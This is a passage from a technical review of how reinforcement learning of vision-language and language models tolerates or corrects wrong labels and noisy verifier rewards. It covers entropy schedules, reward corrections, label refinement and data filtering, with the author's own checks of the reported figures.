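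The second task was to name the breed of a cat or dog from 37 options, with four training images of each breed. Each wrong label was drawn at random from the other 36 breeds. Each training set stayed the same size, so every wrong label replaced a right one.

Before training, the model scored 70.6% on ScreenSpot and 59.2% on the breeds. For each noise rate, the table gives its accuracy after plain GRPO training and how much of the improvement from training on uncorrupted labels it kept, as a share (own calculation).

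| Wrong labels | ScreenSpot accuracy | Share of gain kept | Breed accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.2 | 100% | 70.7 | 100% |
| 20% | 81.8 | 97% | 68.8 | 83% |
| 40% | 79.8 | 79% | 68.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 76.2 | 48% | 68.5 | 81% |
| 60% | 75.8 | 45% | 67.3 | 70% |
| 80% | 72.0 | 12% | 64.7 | 48% |
| 100% | 71.0 | 3% | 54.7 | −39% |

The 0% row refers only to the errors that Xu and colleagues added. ScreenSpot already had errors in about 11% of its examples, according to Wu and colleagues.

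On ScreenSpot, J is roughly one minus the noise rate, because a randomly placed box seldom covers the model's mistaken clicks. Learning slows as J falls, so a run of fixed length should gain less. At 50% noise the model kept about half of its gain, as expected, but the match is loose at other noise rates. At each noise rate, J is almost the same on the breeds as on ScreenSpot, but the model kept much more of its gain on the breeds. One likely reason is that it went through the pet images 24 times and the screenshots only four times, which gave slower learning more time to catch up.

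### When every label is wrong

At 100% noise, J is just below zero on both tasks. It is −1/36 with 37 breeds, and it is slightly negative on ScreenSpot because a correct click never earns a reward and a wrong one rarely does. Under the equation that Rad and colleagues derived, accuracy should therefore fall slowly on both tasks. It fell by 4.5 points on the breeds but stayed about the same on ScreenSpot, going from 70.6% before training to 71.0% after.

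The two runs used different settings, which could explain why their results differed. The ScreenSpot run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, which pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, and the breed run had none. The breed run also gave the model more chances to produce an answer that matched a wrong label. With eight rollouts per image and 24 passes, the model answered each pet question 192 times, compared with 32 times for each screenshot. A wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time has an 85% chance of appearing at least once in 192 attempts, but only a 28% chance in 32 (own arithmetic). Xu and colleagues changed these settings along with the task, so their results can't separate the causes.

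Small differences in the ScreenSpot results may also be due to chance. With 500 test questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Xu and colleagues report a single figure for each setting. Another experiment, in which they added wrong labels to 500 correct ones, gives an idea of how much results can vary. With 250 wrong labels added, plain GRPO reached 78.0%, lower than the 79.8% it reached with only 300 correct labels and 200 wrong ones.

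### Raising entropy, then lowering it

Xu and colleagues' improvement to the training rule controls policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. (A token is a word or part of a word.) At each point in a response, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the entropy is 0.69, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. The method averages this over all the tokens in a rollout and all the rollouts for a question, then adds the average $\bar H$ to the ordinary GRPO loss:

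$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda\,\bar H$$

Training lowers the loss, so a positive $\lambda$ raises entropy and a negative one lowers it. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the first 800 of 1,000 steps and to −0.01 for the last 200. When every label was wrong, entropy rose to about four times its starting value and then fell to about a fifth of that peak.

They reason that GRPO needs varied rollouts because it learns only from the differences between them. A model that settles early on a wrongly labelled answer stops producing the alternatives that could correct it. Higher entropy keeps those alternatives available but also scatters the model's answers, so the second stage concentrates probability on the answers that did well in the first.

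| ScreenSpot accuracy | 100% wrong | 50% wrong | 0% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 71.0 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Entropy lowered throughout | 73.2 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Entropy raised throughout | 73.6 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| Raised, then lowered | 75.8 | 80.2 | 83.6 |
| Lowered, then raised | 70.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 |

With half the labels wrong, the two-stage method scored within two points of plain GRPO trained on uncorrupted labels. The reverse order did worse at every noise rate. Xu and colleagues argue that this is because lowering entropy first makes the rollouts too similar too soon, while the model is still fitting the first noisy rewards, and leaves GRPO with little variety to learn from afterwards. The reverse order also ends with entropy rising, which could lower test accuracy by itself.

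The method needs no extra labels and no estimate of how many existing labels are wrong, but it does need a switching point. Xu and colleagues tried steps 500, 700, 800 and 900, and step 800 scored best at each of the three noise rates they tested, by 0.4 to 1.6 points over the next best. They describe no separate validation set, so they may have chosen step 800 using the same 500 test questions, which would inflate the results slightly.

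They also tried treating examples differently depending on whether their labels were wrong, which a trainer wouldn't normally know. With half the labels wrong, raising entropy on the wrongly labelled examples and lowering it on the others gave 78.0%, and doing the opposite gave 76.8%. Both were below the 80.2% from treating all examples alike and reversing the direction of the entropy adjustment late in training.

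### Tolerance or a separate improvement

With every label wrong, the two-stage method still raised accuracy by 5.2 points over the untrained model. Those labels could hardly have taught the model where to click, so the entropy term must improve accuracy in some way that does not depend on them. Part of the method's advantage over plain GRPO therefore comes from this improvement and not from tolerance of wrong labels, though the method also seems to tolerate them better. Raising the share of added errors from zero to 50% lowered accuracy by 6.0 points with plain GRPO and by 3.4 points with the two-stage method.

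A four-point gap between two ScreenSpot scores is only suggestive on its own, because its standard error is about 2.6 points if the scores are independent. The gap at 100% noise has some further support from Xu and colleagues' repeats of that setting. With four rollouts per question instead of eight, the two-stage method scored 73.8% and plain GRPO 69.8%. With dynamic image resizing, the scores were 74.2% and 70.6%.

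On the breeds, the method scored within a point of plain GRPO at every noise rate and was only 0.1 points better on average (own arithmetic). The results at 100% noise also point to a drawback of raising entropy. Self-gating protects a model whose rollouts all agree on the right answer, but raising entropy breaks up that agreement, so more wrong labels become active. Raising entropy throughout training reduced breed accuracy to 51.0%, below plain GRPO's 54.7%, while lowering entropy throughout kept accuracy at 59.3%, about where it had started.

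### Other tasks and other models

For object detection, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, an older and smaller model, on 975 annotations from 65 categories of the COCO dataset and tested it on 15 other categories. They scored it by mean average precision, which rises when the model finds more objects and falls when it reports false ones. The model scored 9.6 before training. Plain GRPO raised this to 16.0 with correct boxes and 15.9 with half of them wrong, so the errors barely lowered the score. The two-stage method reached 18.4 with correct boxes and 19.5 with half of them wrong.

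When every box was wrong, plain GRPO scored 10.8 and the two-stage method scored 15.5. Lowering entropy throughout gave 15.9, and raising it throughout gave 14.6. Exploring first and consolidating later can't explain the two-stage method's gain over GRPO, because raising or lowering entropy for the whole run worked about as well.

Xu and colleagues also compared four models on ScreenSpot. These are the results with half the labels wrong, plus plain GRPO on uncorrupted labels for comparison.

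| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO, 50% wrong | Two-stage, 50% wrong | Plain GRPO, 0% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 32.8 | 25.2 | 55.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |

Plain GRPO kept between 45% and 63% of its gain in all four (own arithmetic), so the tolerance is not limited to one model. The entropy method is less reliable. It raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 8.6 points but lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's by 7.6, a loss too large to attribute to the size of the test set. Xu and colleagues suggest that if a model is weak at a task, raising entropy early amplifies its wrong answers before it produces a correct one. This fits the ScreenSpot result, where Qwen2-VL-2B started at 11.2%, but the same model also started low in object detection and improved with the method there.

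Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy ScreenSpot labels helps on other screenshots. With half the labels wrong, the two-stage method scored 57.4% on MMBench-GUI L2, compared with 53.8% for plain GRPO and 57.0% for plain GRPO on uncorrupted labels. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test on professional software, the corresponding scores were 18.0%, 13.3% and 16.7%. The ScreenSpot-Pro result is less certain because the number of test tasks is unclear. The paper describes sampling 150 tasks from each of six categories, but every score after training is a whole number of 150ths, which would be unlikely with 900 tasks. If there were only 150 tasks in all, each score has a standard error of about three points (own arithmetic).

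The two-stage method's advantage over plain GRPO mostly disappeared when the researchers trained on MMBench-GUI L2 itself. They chose this benchmark because it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have seen its answers. With half the labels wrong, plain GRPO reached 53.6% and the two-stage method 53.8%, and with none wrong both reached 55.0%. Raising entropy throughout training did better, reaching 56.0% with half the labels wrong and 58.0% with none wrong. Plain GRPO still tolerated the noise well, keeping 86% of its gain with half the labels wrong (this report's calculation).

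### Flipped rewards in mathematics

Experiments on text have tested higher-quality reasoning tasks and larger models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed every reward on a randomly chosen share of the problems. This is harsher than a wrong label because it rewards all wrong answers instead of one.

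With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, where J is 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%. That was most of the gain made with correct rewards, which reached 75.85%. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. Self-gating can't explain this tolerance, because Lv and colleagues used PPO, GRPO's predecessor. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction, so a group of identical rewards can still change the model.

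Their explanation is that a response with a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it does some good. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space to answer.

This result supports their explanation but makes the tolerance of wrong labels less impressive. If training with a reward that ignores the answers can reach 70.21%, correct answers add only 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of them loses 3.8 of those points (own arithmetic). Most of the rise from 5% did not depend on the labels, so wrong labels could not prevent it. They may do more harm in visual tasks if the model has to learn something new from the label, such as what a particular breed looks like.

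The experiment also gave the model little chance to memorise wrong rewards. Lv and colleagues plot 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 problems, or about a third of the pool (own arithmetic), so few problems, if any, would have come up twice. Xu and colleagues' model repeatedly saw the same screenshots and pet photographs with the same wrong labels, so their experiment is closer to ordinary training on a small dataset.

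Lv and colleagues also tested errors that were not randomly generated, by training models to judge the helpfulness of answers to open-ended questions and using those judgements as rewards. A judge with 75% accuracy produced nearly as good a model as one with 85% accuracy. The model trained with the 85% judge was ahead by a net 4% of comparisons, but its lead over the model trained with a 65% judge was 25%. The weakest judge also gave less varied scores, so its error rate may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

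### One error per question or one per rollout

An unreliable verifier, unlike a wrong label, can score one rollout incorrectly and the next correctly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) compared these two kinds of error by training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each of the 374 training problems had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed 10% of the test results in different ways and measured the final score on 90 validation problems with correct tests.

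The model scored 88.4% with correct rewards. Reversing the results for whole groups of 16 rollouts gave 88.3%, reversing them for individual rollouts gave 86.3%, and reversing individual test results gave 85.2%. A second model, GLM4 9B, also scored higher with whole-group errors (89.5%) than with errors in individual rollouts (83.5%). Several of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

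The arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect it. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When a wrong label affects a whole group of rollouts, 10% noise leaves nine groups in ten untouched, and the average training signal keeps 80% of its strength. When errors affect rollouts independently, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one error (own arithmetic). Independent errors also make the rewards vary more, so on a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, they leave only about half of the gap in normalized reward between right and wrong answers (own arithmetic). Lv and colleagues excluded independent errors from their experiments because they expected them only to slow learning.

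Plesner and colleagues varied the rate of whole-group errors, with three to six runs at each rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 89.0% with correct rewards, 88.4% at 20% noise, 87.0% at 30% and 80.6% at 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the loss at 20% noise extends to 2.9 points. At 50% noise, the average fell to 35.5%, below the untrained model's 48.7%, and results varied widely between runs. Training also collapsed at this rate in Lv and colleagues' experiments. These results suggest that J = 0 is more dangerous in practice than Rad and colleagues' equation implies, since the equation predicts only a standstill.

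These results support the view that training can absorb wrong labels, because the reward errors affected whole groups, as a wrong label does. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem whose reward was reversed on one pass usually had a correct reward on the next, whereas a wrong stored label stays wrong on every pass. Tolerance was also lower when the errors came from a model that judged whether each program would pass its tests. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the best score was 70.4%, compared with 90.0% with correct rewards.

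### What the model can already do

Tolerance also varies widely between models. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B tolerated 40% of problems reversed, although it learned more slowly than the 7B model. The Llama-3.1-8B model that collapsed at 30% is larger than either, and Lv and colleagues attribute its collapse to weaker reasoning before training.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that the same model can tolerate wrong labels in one subject but not in another. They corrupted up to 90% of the labels in mathematics, science and graph problems. Qwen models tolerated the wrong labels well in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered heavily, but got worse on graph problems once half the labels were wrong. Llama also got worse at that level, but in mathematics. Its training reward rose about as fast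 with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong labels.

Their measurements also raise a doubt about the reasoning behind the entropy method. Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's throughout training, yet Llama learned less that carried over to new problems. Diversity alone did not predict which models would cope, and a better predictor was how often a model's reasoning supported its answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which disputes the whole case for tolerance, reports that two other changes to the training rule, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, did no better than plain GRPO on truly noisy data.

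Rahman and colleagues had more success by preparing the model before reinforcement learning. They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model further pretraining on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on solutions that spelled out the reasoning. The model could then learn from noisy rewards that it had failed to learn from before. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not work. This method still requires good examples of reasoning, so it moves some of the need for reliable data to an earlier stage of training.

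## The view that rewards can be corrected during training

Changing the training rule or preparing the model beforehand leaves the wrong rewards in place. Some researchers instead try to correct the rewards during training. If they know how often the verifier makes mistakes, they can adjust every reward for the average error. They can also replace labels that look doubtful or drop those examples. Most of the methods below have results only on text, except for a correction for agents that operate computers and a filter for video annotations.

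### Undoing the average error

The verifier's errors move the average rewards of right and wrong answers away from 1 and 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, restore the original averages with what they call a backward correction. They subtract the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divide the result by J, the share of the true signal that survives the errors:

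$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2, or 0.7. The correction changes a reward of 1 to (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.29, and a reward of 0 to (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer receives 1.29 four times in five and −0.14 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. A wrong answer receives 1.29 one time in ten and −0.14 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.

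The correction works only on average. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts now receives a reward of 1.29 instead of 1, which makes that individual error larger. The formula also needs good estimates of both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1, and the two possible rewards become 6 and −4.

### Why group normalization cancels the correction

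In ordinary GRPO, the backward correction does nothing. Suppose the verifier accepts five of the eight rollouts about the mugs. The corrected rewards are 1.29 for those five and −0.14 for the other three, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The advantage of an accepted rollout is therefore $(1.29 - 0.75)/0.69 = +0.77$, the same as without the correction. This happens with any correction that multiplies every reward by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

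$$\frac{(a\tilde r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a\,\sigma} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's uncorrected rewards. The correction therefore has to come after group normalization or replace it. Cai and colleagues replace it with a method that subtracts the average reward of the group's other rollouts from each corrected reward, then divides by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

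Even then, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or about 1.43 when J = 0.7, because subtracting an average removes the added constant. If the errors are random, they shrink the average update without changing its direction, and this factor restores its size. In simple gradient descent, raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty in proportion would have the same effect.

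### A correction that needs only one rate

The false-positive rate is often hard to measure, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that uses only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It replaces the advantage with a weight of $\rho^-$ for an accepted rollout and $\rho^- - 1$ for a rejected one. With a false-negative rate of 20%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8.

A right answer then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8$, which is zero. If the false-positive rate is 10%, a wrong answer has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or −0.7, which is minus J. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong answers and does not directly change the probability of right ones. Right answers still become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

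These weights are the observed reward minus 0.8. In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the constant still matters in practice because training uses small batches, clipping and a KL penalty. They may be right, but because the average update is the same, the proof that the method's average update points in the correct direction applies equally to the uncorrected rewards.

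The forward correction also removes GRPO's self-gating, which gives rollouts zero weight when they all earn the same reward. It does not subtract the group's mean, because doing so would cancel the correction. If all eight rollouts correctly answer A and the label is wrongly B, each one therefore gets −0.8 instead of zero. These equal weights average out over many samples, but they add noise to any single update.

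### Estimating the rate through appeals

During training, Cai and colleagues first score every answer with a rule-based checker. A small language model called TinyV then rechecks a random 10% of the rejected answers, and the researchers scale up the number it accepts to estimate the false-negative rate.

Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks about 60 of the rejected answers and accepts 15. That suggests about 150 of the 600 are correct, so the estimated false-negative rate is 150/(150 + 400), or 27%. The researchers average this estimate over successive updates to smooth it. The calculation assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV correctly judges the answers it rechecks.

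They tested the procedure on four models trained with written mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
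| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts at each problem, the full method helped two of the four models and slightly hurt the other two. Restoring rewards through appeals without the forward correction lowered the scores of three of the four models, so the gain must come from the new weights or from their combination with the appeals.

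It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing the error rate. In a separate test with a true false-negative rate of 20%, Cai and colleagues ran the forward correction with estimates of that rate ranging from 10% to 30%, and the results barely changed. They interpret this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the estimate mattered little and the benefit came from abandoning group normalization.

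Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They set the false-negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate at 20% for all of them. Uncorrected training lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict slower learning, not a loss. Restoring the size of the update should not turn a loss into a gain of 11 points either, so something else about the corrected update must have helped.

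### Correcting the normalization as well

El Mansouri and colleagues divide by a standard deviation, as GRPO does, but try to estimate what that standard deviation would have been with a perfect verifier. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards, then subtract the part that comes from the verifier's errors.

When the model gets a question right five times in eight and the error rates are 10% and 20%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.507. The errors contribute 0.273 of this. The remaining 0.234 is the variance of the clean rewards, which matches their standard deviation of 0.484 in the mug example (own arithmetic).

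A group of eight gives only a rough estimate of this quantity. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight rollouts, the formula gives a variance of −0.087 (own arithmetic), which is impossible. The method then substitutes a small positive minimum. The choice of minimum matters because dividing by a very small number would produce very large advantages. Such groups are common when the model is usually right and the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers.

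El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data to estimate the error rates, which is 1,494 examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, then counted the mistakes of a reward model, a network that scores answers without a stored label. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. These rates may not hold during training, because the model being trained can make mistakes that are more convincing than a correct solution with altered numbers.

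Most of the experiments used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. With two reward models and two small language models, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. In Dr. GRPO, the correction is only a multiplication by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. A useful control would be an uncorrected run with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty.

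One result suggests that such a control might do well. With artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, corrected training brought Llama-3.2-1B to 71.0% on GSM8K, above the 65.7% it reached with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Alternatively, the original settings may have made updates too small for this model, in which case larger updates would have helped with clean rewards too.

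When added to ordinary GRPO, the full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. The researchers also tested correcting the rewards while keeping the usual normalization, which scored 72.8% and 73.1%. Their algebra shows that this version should train the same way as uncorrected GRPO, so the 3.7-point gap between 76.5% and 72.8% is probably chance, although they take the 72.8% as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. That gap is larger than either gain from the full correction.

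El Mansouri and colleagues trained only on text and code, so their results, like those of Cai and colleagues, do not show how well the corrections work with images.

### A test on computer screens

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tested the backward correction on a multimodal task. They trained an agent that clicks, types and scrolls to carry out instructions on a computer. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task. The researchers estimated this judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using a third of their 7,560 tasks, for which they knew the true outcomes.

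They trained the agent with PPO, which has no group normalization to cancel the correction. The agent's success rate rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on a macOS benchmark, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. The average gain was 12.6 percentage points, of which 7.5 came from training on the judge's uncorrected verdicts and 5.1 from the correction.

This shows that the method can help when the rewards come from a model that judges images. But the correction applies the same shift and scale to every task on a given operating system, so it cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. It also depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. An agent could learn to stop at a screen that only looks finished, which would raise the false-positive rate above the estimate.

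### Why error rates do not identify wrong labels

All of these corrections were designed for a verifier that makes scattered mistakes. But on the mug question, where the label B is wrong, J is −2/3, even if J for the whole training set is 0.7. A correction based on the overall J raises the reward for answering B from 1 to 1.29.

Appeals would help with only half of the problem. If the second verifier solved the question independently, it might restore the reward for some rollouts that correctly answered A. But only rejected answers can be appealed, so rollouts that incorrectly answered B would keep their reward. Repairing such a question requires finding the bad label.

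### Replacing a label with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement, uses the model's own answers to find wrong labels. It relies on their finding that accuracy on wrongly labelled questions also rises early in training, so the right answer to such a question can become the model's most common one even though it is never rewarded.

On each pass through the data, the method records the most common answer to each question and that answer's pass rate, the share of rollouts that give it. After five passes, it begins to replace a question's label if the pass rate has a fitted slope of more than 0.05 per pass and the current most common answer is also the one that has been most common most often in the past.

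Suppose the mug question has the wrong label B, and A is the most common answer on each of the first five passes, given by three, four, five, five and six of the eight rollouts. The slope is 0.0875 per pass, and the most common answer has never changed. The method therefore uses A as the label on this pass, so the correct answer now earns a reward.

Yang and colleagues added refinement to their experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, in which between 10% and 90% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the average mathematics scores. The untrained model scored 24.8.

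| Wrong labels | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The average gain was 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 with active noise. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the gains were 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. The method was most useful when half the labels were wrong. With 90% active noise, it only brought the model back to about its untrained score, perhaps because there were too few good labels to learn from.

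Unlike the corrections based on error rates, this method changes which answers earn a reward, and Yang and colleagues could check its choices against the true answers. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement labels were right. On the questions the method did not relabel, the majority answer was right less than 70% of the time. Dropping either condition lowered the accuracy of the replacements by about 20%.

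The original labels remained useful too. Training on majority answers alone reached 36.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.9 for refinement with active noise in half the labels. The method also improved results on a larger set of 4,000 problems, adding 3.6 points with active noise and 5.6 with inactive noise.

A common filter from image classification did much worse. It trains on the examples with the smallest loss, on the assumption that correct labels are easier to fit. With half the labels wrong and active, this filter reduced the mathematics score from 35.5 to 18.1, while choosing examples at random gave 34.8. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss in GRPO often means the rollouts were all correct or all incorrect, so the filter selects examples that teach the model little.

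Refinement needs several passes over the same questions to build up a history, so it does not suit training that uses each example only once. *DE-Venus* (2026) also corrects labels during training. It describes a framework for language models that corrects noisy labels in a branch separate from the steps that select data and create rewards for unlabelled questions.

### When the model misreads the image

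Yang and colleagues tested refinement only on text and name vision-language models as future work. Refinement may work less well on images because it measures agreement among rollouts, not accuracy. If the model mistakes the sugar bowl for a mug, most of its rollouts may count four mugs and reason correctly from that number, giving the wrong answer B a steady majority.

Training on other images could then make the model more confident in its mistake. If the share of B answers rises steadily, both conditions for replacement are met, and the method replaces the correct label A with B. If the annotator made the same mistake as the model, the label already matches the majority answer, so the method cannot detect the error. Such agreement occurred in the audit by Neuhaus and Hein.

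When the model favors a wrong answer, more rollouts make the majority vote more likely to pick it. Suppose the right answer is A, but the model answers B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. B wins the majority 73% of the time with nine rollouts and about 95% of the time with 65 (own arithmetic). Yang and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong replacement falls as the number of rollouts grows, but their proof assumes that the right answer is more likely than its competitors. Their explanation of why right answers emerge also assumes that the model favors the right answer over the wrong label when training begins. Neither assumption holds when the rollouts share a misreading.

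This could also happen in mathematics if a problem contains a trap that catches most attempts. It seems more likely with images because every rollout starts from the same encoding of the picture, and sampling different words does not change how the sugar bowl was encoded. A direct test would run refinement on images with known labels and count how many correct labels it overwrites.

Boxes and time intervals pose a more practical problem because two rollouts seldom give exactly the same coordinates. The method would need a rule for which answers count as the same before it could find a majority.

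### Dropping doubtful video intervals

In *VideoTG-R1*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for training examples in which an event happens more than once in a video but the annotator marked only one occurrence. They drop these examples instead of relabelling them. In one video, water hits the rocks at the beginning and the end, but the label leaves out the end. A model that finds the second occurrence gets no credit for it.

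To detect this, Dong and colleagues cut the labelled interval out of the video and give the rest to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tell it which seconds are missing and ask how many seconds of the described event remain. The score is the answer divided by the length of the labelled interval, so if the model finds four more seconds of an event with a ten-second label, the score is 0.4. They discard every example that scores above zero, which removes at least 39% of each of their eight source datasets.

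The filter runs before training, and a second step changes the examples during training. Dong and colleagues have the model locate each event several times and call an example hard if its best answer has an IoU of 0.3 or less with the label. In hard examples, they hide part of the video outside the labelled interval so the model has less to search. The hidden share starts at one half and falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. They also vary where the event falls in the visible part so the model can't learn to always answer with the middle.

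They tested both steps with GRPO on 10% of a large training set, about 21,000 examples. The table gives the mean IoU on two benchmarks.

| Training data | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 55.4 | 38.1 |
| Random 10% | 53.8 | 37.4 |
| Filtered 10% | 55.3 | 39.8 |
| Filtered 10%, with hiding | 55.9 | 40.6 |

The filter raised scores by 1.5 and 2.4 points over a random selection of the same size, and hiding parts of the video added less than a point on each benchmark. The complete method matched or beat training on all the data while using 17% of the compute. With supervised fine-tuning, the same filter added 8.2 and 5.2 points, so GRPO was already robust to much of the faulty data.

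*TimeLens* had to correct both benchmarks, so gains of one or two points on the original labels may not carry over to the corrected ones.

The kind of check also mattered. When Dong and colleagues had the model judge whether the labelled interval itself matched the description, and selected examples on that basis, the results were worse than with random selection. They reason that people had already checked those intervals carefully, so the model's judgments mostly added errors. But about a quarter of the selected examples came from InternVid-VTime, whose labels came from a model rather than from people. The result may therefore reflect how poorly a seven-billion-parameter model judges intervals more than how good the intervals were.

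Hiding parts of the video also carries a risk, because it depends on the label being correct. If an example looks hard only because its label marks the wrong interval, the method may hide the real event and leave the model with only the wrong interval to choose. The filter should remove many of these examples first, since it looks for the event outside the labeled interval, but it will miss those where the filtering model cannot find the event either.

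## The view that labels must be cleaned before training

Some researchers doubt that any correction made during training can replace checking the labels beforehand. Zhu and Kang argue this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a study of text-only models. They mainly dispute an experiment in which a model got much better at mathematics even though every label was supposedly wrong.

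### Gains from rewards that ignore the answer

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Reward | Which responses earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
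| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Those that match a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Each wrong label was the model's most common answer to a question, used only when it disagreed with the stored answer. The model already produced these answers, so the labels affected training from the start, yet they gave most of the gain that correct labels did.

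The result did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-label rewards. Even Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than correct labels changed its score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that the large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper's conference summary recommends testing several model families and including such rewards as a control. Testing several families matters because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

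### Habit, clipping, memory or strength

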